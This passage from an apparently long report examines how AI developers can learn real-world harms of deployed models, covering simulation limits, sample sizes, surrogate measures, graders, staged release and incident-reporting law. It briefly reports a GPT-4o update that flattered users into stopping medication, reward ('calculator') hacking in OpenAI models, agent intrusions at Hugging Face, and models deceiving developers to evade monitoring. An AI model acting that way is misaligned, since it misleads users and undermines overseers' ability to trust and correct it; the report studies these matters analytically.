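With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, stopping after 50 steps omits at most about 0.05 of a discounted total that could be as high as 10. But this assumes that every simulated step is correct. With ε = 0.01, Hε is 0.5 after 50 steps. A longer simulation omits less of the future reward but adds steps where the model can make errors.

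### Computing and observing

Simulation can still teach people things they didn't know. In the late 1980s, researchers studying the blood-pressure drug felodipine used grapefruit juice to hide the taste of alcohol, and found unexpectedly high levels of the drug in their volunteers' blood. The juice turned out to block CYP3A4, an enzyme that breaks down felodipine. Scientists could then expect a similar interaction with other drugs that the enzyme breaks down, such as the cholesterol drug simvastatin.

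A simulator that encodes both facts can work out the second step for thousands of drugs overnight, including combinations that no doctor has considered. It does this by computing what follows from things already known. But a simulator built a year before the felodipine study, from every medical text then in print, would have predicted an ordinary level of the drug, and someone had to measure the blood to find out otherwise.

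Information theory has a precise version of this limit. Let W be some fact about the world, D everything the simulator has to work with (its training data and whatever its users give it), and S the outcomes it simulates. The simulator produces S from D and random numbers alone, so

I(S; W) ≤ I(D; W),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Simulated outcomes can never contain more information about the world than the data behind them. A million simulated patients add nothing to D.

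Computing can still help despite the inequality, because people often fail to extract what D contains. For example, the repaired billing patch reuses its request numbers, but the provider deletes them after 24 hours. If the provider's documentation includes the deletion rule, a simulator given that documentation could run a two-day outage and find the second charge before any customer does. Running real code in a closed environment also computes consequences, and does so more reliably. If the provider never wrote the rule down, only a real outage or asking the provider will reveal it.

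A simulator fills gaps with plausible text, so a developer often can't tell which of these situations it is in. A simulator asked about felodipine and grapefruit juice before the discovery would have described a healthy volunteer as fluently as anything else. Vivalt's result that models give wider ranges when they are less accurate is encouraging. But models widen their ranges when a question appears hard, and this one would have appeared easy in 1988.

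The same problem applies to people's reactions to a new AI model. A simulator's data on how people respond to chatbots comes from earlier chatbots, so some of what the developer wants to know is not yet in any data.

### Whether better models will close the gap

One argument that models will be able to simulate people and consequences is that their predictions of human behaviour have improved quickly. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models could forecast the results of a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecast and real effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.89 for GPT-4, slightly above the 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts.

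Much of the knowledge that current models seem to lack may also be available to them but unused. A stronger model could read the provider's documentation more carefully, remember step 3 at step 20, and think of the two-day outage without a prompt. Liang and colleagues likewise expect hindsight simulation to improve as world models become more accurate. An imperfect simulator can still be useful. Economists and governments often have to act without a trial, as Vivalt points out, so a forecast only has to beat the guess they would otherwise make.

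More capable models haven't reliably been better at imitating people. In Zhou and colleagues' index of resemblance to users, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. Scores rose with ability only among OpenAI's GPT models. One plausible reason is that developers train models to be clear, patient and helpful, and real customers often aren't. The study includes none of the strongest current models, so the pattern may have changed, but its results give no reason to assume that the next model will imitate customers better.

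Vivalt's figures are consistent with both views. On the papers released from May 2026, which every model could attempt, the mean squared error was 0.030 for GPT-5.1 and between 0.021 and 0.024 for the five newer models. Most of the improvement came between GPT-5.1 and the newer models, which differ little from one another. They may be nearing the limit of how well a study's result can be predicted from its plan. The small differences could also reflect the sample of only 21 papers, since a few bad forecasts account for much of the error.

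*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that some things can be learned only through real use, however capable the model. Much of what matters in an organisation is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and seeing what goes wrong. In the billing patch example, the payment provider's engineers may know that their system slows down on the first of the month without having written it down, and a company that connects to the system finds out by sending it charges.

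Their argument is strongest for facts that nobody has recorded and for reactions to things that don't exist yet. It is weaker for the many cases where the facts are recorded but scattered. In those cases, better models will probably make simulation much more useful, and simulations might well find the 24-hour rule. But a better model still can't prove that a particular simulated rate is right, because ε compares that rate with the real one, which the simulator doesn't have.

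So far, real data has been the more dependable way to improve simulators. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a fairly small model on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. On studies it had never seen, its predictions were 26% closer to the spread of real answers than the same model's predictions before this training, and 13% closer than those of the larger GPT-4o. Another option is to collect some human data and supplement it with simulated answers. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when model predictions make an experiment's estimates more precise, and how to divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions. Their method uses people's real answers to correct the model's errors, so experimenters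 still need a human sample, though it can be smaller.

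## Collecting real outcomes from limited use

A developer needs some real outcomes to correct a simulator. If its newest model has few outside users, the developer must get those outcomes from a small amount of use. The amount of use required depends on how rare the harm is and on whether the developer wants to rule the harm out or compare two models.

### How many cases are enough

If a developer follows up n uses of a model and finds that none led to harm, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 uses without harm, for example, the developer can be 95% confident that harm follows fewer than about 1 use in 1,000. This is the reverse of the 3/p rule for live agent tests, by which a test needs about 30,000 uses to be likely to show a harm that occurs in 1 use in 10,000.

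The developer has to find out what happened after each of those uses. Thirty thousand users who never complained are not 30,000 clean uses.

Comparing two models usually takes more cases. To detect a change in a harm rate from p₁ to p₂, the developer needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people using each model. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, n is 7.85 × 0.0344 / 0.000025, or about 10,800.

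| What the developer wants to know | Followed-up cases needed |
|---|---|
| Is the harm rarer than 1 in 1,000? | 3,000, if none ends in harm |
| Is the harm rarer than 1 in 10,000? | 30,000, if none ends in harm |
| Did the harm fall from 2.0% to 1.0%? | 2,300 with each model |
| Did the harm fall from 2.0% to 1.5%? | 10,800 with each model |
| Did the harm fall from 2.0% to 1.8%? | 73,000 with each model |
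| Did the harm fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000? | 470,000 with each model |

These figures assume that the cases are independent, but outcomes tend to be correlated among patients who see the same clinician and among patches to the same codebase. If cases come in groups of m with a within-group correlation of ρ, the developer must multiply the number of cases needed for a comparison by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In the Penda trial each clinical officer saw about 90 patients, so a correlation of only 0.01 would nearly double the 10,800.

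Detecting a change in a common event takes far fewer cases. Physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of Penda's visits without AI Consult and 50% with it. By the same formula, about 800 visits in each group would be enough to detect that difference. A developer with a few thousand users can therefore measure expert ratings well but patients' health only poorly, and may be tempted to use the ratings instead.

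### When an early measure can stand in for a later one

Medical researchers met this problem long before AI developers did. Survival in a cancer trial can take years to observe, so they often measure whether the tumour shrinks. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for calling such a measure a surrogate. Once you know the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received must tell you nothing more about the true outcome. If Y is the outcome, S the surrogate and W the treatment, then

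P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

For an AI developer, W could be the model that wrote a reply, S the grader's label and Y whether harm followed. The condition then requires replies with the same label to be equally likely to lead to harm, whichever model wrote them. A more persuasive model breaks the condition, because more people act on its unflagged mistakes.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures, because one rarely captures everything a treatment does. Suppose a school system tries smaller classes and wants to know the effect on graduation years later. It measures the effect on maths and reading scores now, and uses older records to learn how the two scores together predict graduation. If smaller classes raise maths by 2 points and reading by 1, and in the records each maths point goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher and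 each reading point with one 0.3 points higher, the predicted effect is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.3 percentage points.

The method rests on three assumptions. Only chance or known characteristics may determine who gets the treatment. The early measures must satisfy Prentice's condition. They must also predict the outcome in the same way in the old records as in the new experiment, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

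Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. Researchers had randomly assigned people to the programme and followed them for nine years. In Riverside, it raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set the long-term Riverside results aside and used data on 13,725 people in three other places to estimate how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted the nine-year average. With six quarters of Riverside data, their estimate came close to the 6.4-point effect, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the original estimate.

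This result is encouraging because the Riverside participants differed substantially from the others and their programme put more emphasis on taking any job quickly. But it comes from one programme, and the early measures included employment itself. An expert's rating of a doctor's notes is much less closely related to a patient's recovery than employment in the first year is to employment in the ninth.

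It is also hard to know when the assumptions hold. Usually nobody observes both the treatment and the long-term outcome for the same people, and Athey and colleagues point out that the data then can't test Prentice's condition. Hidden differences between people are another problem, according to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024). For example, people who check a chatbot's answer with a pharmacist may both rate the chatbot lower and come to less harm. Old records would then link low ratings with less harm, although the ratings don't affect anyone's health.

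### A heart drug that worked on the monitor

A well-known failure of a surrogate comes from heart medicine. Doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so they had reason to expect that drugs that suppressed the extra beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested three of these drugs.

The researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and checked their heartbeats on a portable monitor. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and the researchers randomly assigned only those patients to a drug or a placebo. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients who took encainide or flecainide died within an average of ten months (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 who took a matching placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch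 gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

Every patient in the main stage had already passed the test that doctors relied on. Fainting and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so these milder events gave no warning either. The extra heartbeats did predict death in untreated patients, but the drugs also affected patients in some way that the monitor didn't measure and the researchers couldn't identify.

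A developer that trains a model to draw fewer flags is in a similar position to those doctors. Even if flags predict harm well in ordinary traffic, training may remove the flags without removing the harm, or cause a new harm that the grader doesn't check for.

CAST also shows that a small study can be enough when the harm is large. By the sample-size formula, a study with about 360 people in each group would usually detect a rise from 3.0% to 7.7%.

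Early measures have worked better for internet companies. These companies change their products constantly and care about results months away, but most of their experiments last a few weeks at most. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities largely agreed that a short test usually gets the direction of the long-term effect right. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

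The exceptions concern quality, which matters most for advice. When Microsoft's Bing deliberately made its search results worse for some users, those users refined their searches more because they needed more attempts to finish the same task, then gradually came back less often. Facebook randomly chose a group of users and weakened the ranking rules that push down clickbait for them. After one month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A developer that counts messages could similarly mistake a worse chatbot for a better one.

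The experts also said that simple early measures can fail for new products and radical changes, and concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. Most of their evidence concerns activity and revenue, so we can learn little from it about how well early measures predict injury.

### Calibrating a grader on followed-up cases

A developer can use a small set of followed-up cases to correct a grader that scores everything. Suppose the grader gives each transcript a predicted probability of harm p, and the developer learns the true outcome Y (1 for harm, 0 for none) in a random sample. Then

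harm rate ≈ average of p over all transcripts + average of (Y − p) over the sample.

The second term corrects the grader's average error, so the estimate is right on average even if the grader is poor. A better grader only makes the estimate more precise. If the grader's predictions explain a share R² of the variation in outcomes, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 − R²), so a grader that explains a fifth of the variation cuts the error by only about a tenth. The reduction will usually be smaller for rare harms, because their timing depends mostly on facts missing from the transcript.

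The developer can learn more by sampling flagged conversations at a higher rate than unflagged ones. In the earlier invented example, the grader flagged 10 of 100,000 conversations, so a random 1,000 would probably include none of them. The developer should follow up all 10 plus a random sample of the rest, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. But if it follows up 1,000 unflagged conversations and finds no harm, the upper limit on their harm rate is still 0.3%, or about 300 per 100,000. A sample this small can show that the grader misses common harms, but it can't confirm that the grader catches rare ones.

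The developer can use the same cases to test a simulator by running it on each case before anyone looks at the real result, then comparing the two. About 300 cases would probably be enough to show that a simulator leaves out something that happens 1% of the time, such as the payment provider's late response. The sample also has to resemble the people the developer cares about, which is the comparability assumption again. For example, people who agree to a phone call two weeks later may be more careful with advice than those who refuse.

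### What a company learns from its own use

Internal deployment is the easiest source of outcomes because the developer can see both what the model did and what happened afterwards. It has the transcript in which the model wrote a patch, the commit, and the bug fix three months later. A firm can learn a lot this way, as Tran and colleagues' study of running costs showed. Internal research also produces outcomes. If a model proposes a change to the training method, staff find out within weeks whether it helped.

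Limited use can produce many sessions, such as the roughly 120,000 employee coding sessions that OpenAI used for its agent simulations. If a company traced that many sessions and found none that caused a particular failure, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on that failure's rate at 1 in 40,000 sessions. The true limit would be higher, because the sessions share codebases, tools and reviewers, and because another company's payment provider may behave differently.

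A developer could also run an experiment on its own staff, assigning each incoming coding task at random to the old model or the new one, then counting bug fixes and reverts for 90 days. Random assignment would remove a weakness of the field studies of merged code, in which programmers may have given agents the easier jobs.

Internal use provides little outcome data on patients, consumers or strangers. Employees probably ask the model about their health and savings, but an employer has good reasons not to collect their medical records or bank statements, and an AI company's staff are a poor sample of the public. Internal use affects strangers only by accident, as in the 2026 intrusions, and the developer may learn of such accidents late or not at all.

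### Pilots, staged release and trials

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues list silent shadow trials, clinical pilots and staged rollouts as forms of controlled use that can come before a broad launch of a health product.

In a silent trial, the model runs on real cases but nobody sees its output. The advice can't help or hurt anyone. The developer can't learn how people respond to it, but can learn whether the model's warnings were right. At Penda, the software ran silently for the officers without the tool, and raised red alerts about a patient who later died. With enough silent alerts, a developer could estimate how often a red alert precedes a bad outcome under ordinary care.

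In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small share of users, waits, and widens access if nothing goes wrong. The table of sample sizes shows what each stage can establish. If a stage follows up 3,000 users and finds no harm, it can rule out a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 users. But a stage of that size has only about a one in four chance of including any case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000. The developer also has to choose the early users at random. If the keenest customers go first, any difference between their outcomes and everyone else's may come from the customers rather than the model.

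Random assignment turns a staged release into a trial, because the people still waiting become the comparison group. Large platforms already have the systems to do this. Those with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues. But they seldom have data on real outcomes. To learn whether advice worked, somebody has to phone the patient or get permission to see the account, which costs much more than counting clicks. That expense is the main reason trials like Penda's are rare, and the follow-up it pays for is what makes them informative.

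### Incident reports

Some harms come to light only because someone reports them. The report may come from the system's developer, the company that uses it, a user, a researcher or a journalist. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database accept submissions from anyone, and the OECD's monitor gathers incidents from news stories.

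Public complaints can get a fault fixed quickly. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it encouraging people to stop taking medication and endorsing conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update by 29 April, about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue for formal reporting channels. The fault affected nearly everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. Posts about a duller fault that affects only a few people, such as a wrong dosing schedule for one medicine, would have spread much less.

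Even good reports rarely show how often a problem occurs, since a hundred complaints could come from a thousand uses or a billion. Dai and colleagues point to the system that US health agencies use for vaccines. Anyone can report a suspected side effect, and officials compare the frequency of reports with what they would expect without the vaccine. That is how heart inflammation stood out after COVID-19 vaccination. The comparison requires knowing roughly how many people received the vaccine. For a chatbot, hardly anyone but the developer knows the number of uses.

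Other gaps make reports hard to use. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses, which aviation and other high-risk industries routinely collect. People who report incidents often don't have the conversation itself. The European Commission's draft template has a field for an incident's end date but doesn't define "end date", so one company could enter the day it fixed the software and another the day the harm stopped. The template's description of who was affected focuses on users, which would leave out the tenant who lost his plumber.

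The law fills few of these gaps so far.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Covers high-risk systems, whose main duties the EU has postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
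| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" at developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same kinds of incident as in California | Not the same in every detail as California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

California's four kinds of incident are theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

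These definitions are meant for the disasters that legislators worry about, and they would not require a report if the billing patch charged thousands of customers twice, or if the man with the toothache had an allergic reaction to the amoxicillin. Under the EU rules, a hospital stay could count as serious harm to health, but only if the rules cover that type of chatbot. The intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably qualify under California's definition only if investigators decided that the agents had deceived OpenAI and raised catastrophic risk.

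Lower reporting thresholds would bring in more cases but also give officials more reports to read. Sidhu and colleagues describe an open debate over whether companies should have to report minor incidents and near misses. Wider reporting would be most useful for learning about ordinary harm if companies also had to state how many total uses their reports came from.

### Results that arrive after the next model

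Outcomes take time to observe, and the leading models don't lead for long. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the median model at the top of that index stayed there for seven weeks.

A 14-day follow-up, as in the Penda trial, fits into the seven weeks that a model stays in the lead, but a 90-day check for reverted code takes too long. Even for a patch that the model writes on its first day in the lead, the 90 days end about six weeks after another model has overtaken it.

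A trial has to enrol people before it can follow them up. Penda's clinics handle about 400,000 visits a year, or 7,700 a week. If every visit joined the study, enrolling the 21,600 patients required to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take nearly three weeks, and following the last of them would take another two. Enrolling the roughly 139,000 patients that one of the trial's co-authors thought necessary would take 18 weeks.

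People keep using a model after better ones are released, so results that arrive late still protect its remaining users. Those results are less useful for improving the model itself. Vadlamani and colleagues note that companies must correct deployed systems quickly, which rules out retraining the whole model. Companies can change the model's instructions or add a filter, and leave the deeper fault for the next generation.

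Wide release also loses outcome signals, so synthetic deployment should not be compared with a world in which developers learn what happened to all their users. Suppose a harm follows 1 use in 10,000, and a public model gets 10 million uses in seven weeks. About 1,000 people would be harmed. If only 1 in 1,000 of them complains in a way that the developer can trace to the model, the developer receives one signal. A pilot with 30,000 uses and complete follow-up would produce three signals on average, and would harm about three people instead of 1,000.

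The reporting rate in this example is invented, and nobody seems to know the real one for chatbots, but the billing patch, the toothache and the tenant suggest it is low. For any harm a developer has decided to track, a modest number of followed-up cases can be more useful than a huge number of cases whose outcomes nobody observed.

Wide use is better than a pilot at uncovering harms that nobody thought to track, especially among unusual users. A pilot of 30,000 people may include no one with a particular rare illness, and its organisers may not ask the question that would reveal the problem. Millions of users will include people with that illness, and one of them may post about the problem.

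### Whether lessons carry over

One reply to the delay problem is that late results are still useful for the next model, because much of what developers learn from outcomes is about the world and stays true when the model changes. For example, amoxicillin will still be a kind of penicillin. If a company discovers that its payment provider deletes request numbers after 24 hours, it can permanently add that rule to the test environment.

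Lessons about people probably carry over in part to other models. People may well keep leaving out symptoms and ignoring good advice, as they did in Bean and colleagues' study and at Penda, but how often they do so will depend on the model.

Lessons about a model's behavior are the least dependable. The rate of calculator hacking in OpenAI's models more than tripled from one model to the next, so the earlier rate was a poor guide to the later one.

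Statistical work on surrogates helps to sort these cases. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) explains that a surrogate index assumes the link between early and late results is the same for treated and untreated people, and the same in old and new experiments. Athey and colleagues show that if the link has changed between the old data and the new, the resulting error is small as long as the treatment hardly moves the early measures. A minor update that barely changes the flag rate is therefore fairly safe to judge by the old link, provided it doesn't change how people act on unflagged replies. The old link is least reliable after a large jump in ability, which is also when a developer most needs guidance.

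Developers can also apply a lesson too broadly. The CAST researchers wrote that they didn't know whether their result applied to other patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, argues that doctors then avoided the drug in many kinds of heart disease that the trial had never covered, without direct evidence that it was harmful there. An AI developer that saw one model give bad advice about medicines might likewise keep a much better successor from answering questions about them at all, and so never collect the outcomes that could change its mind.

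Athey and colleagues propose building a library of early measures that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that researchers can rely on them in the next one. For AI, an entry could record that bug fixes in the first month have predicted bug fixes over a year for the last four models. Researchers would add an entry for each new model and use its results to test the earlier entries.

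The test can be small if the harm is fairly common among flagged cases. Suppose harm followed 5% of flagged conversations with last year's model. If that rate still holds, the developer can expect about 10 harms when it follows up 200 flagged conversations with the new model. If it finds 20, the link between flags and harm has almost certainly changed, since chance alone would produce that many less than 1% of the time. The developer then knows that its grader understates the danger and can correct for it. But if the harm takes 90 days to appear, the developer will already be testing another model by then, and will have to assume that the link hasn't changed again since the last check.
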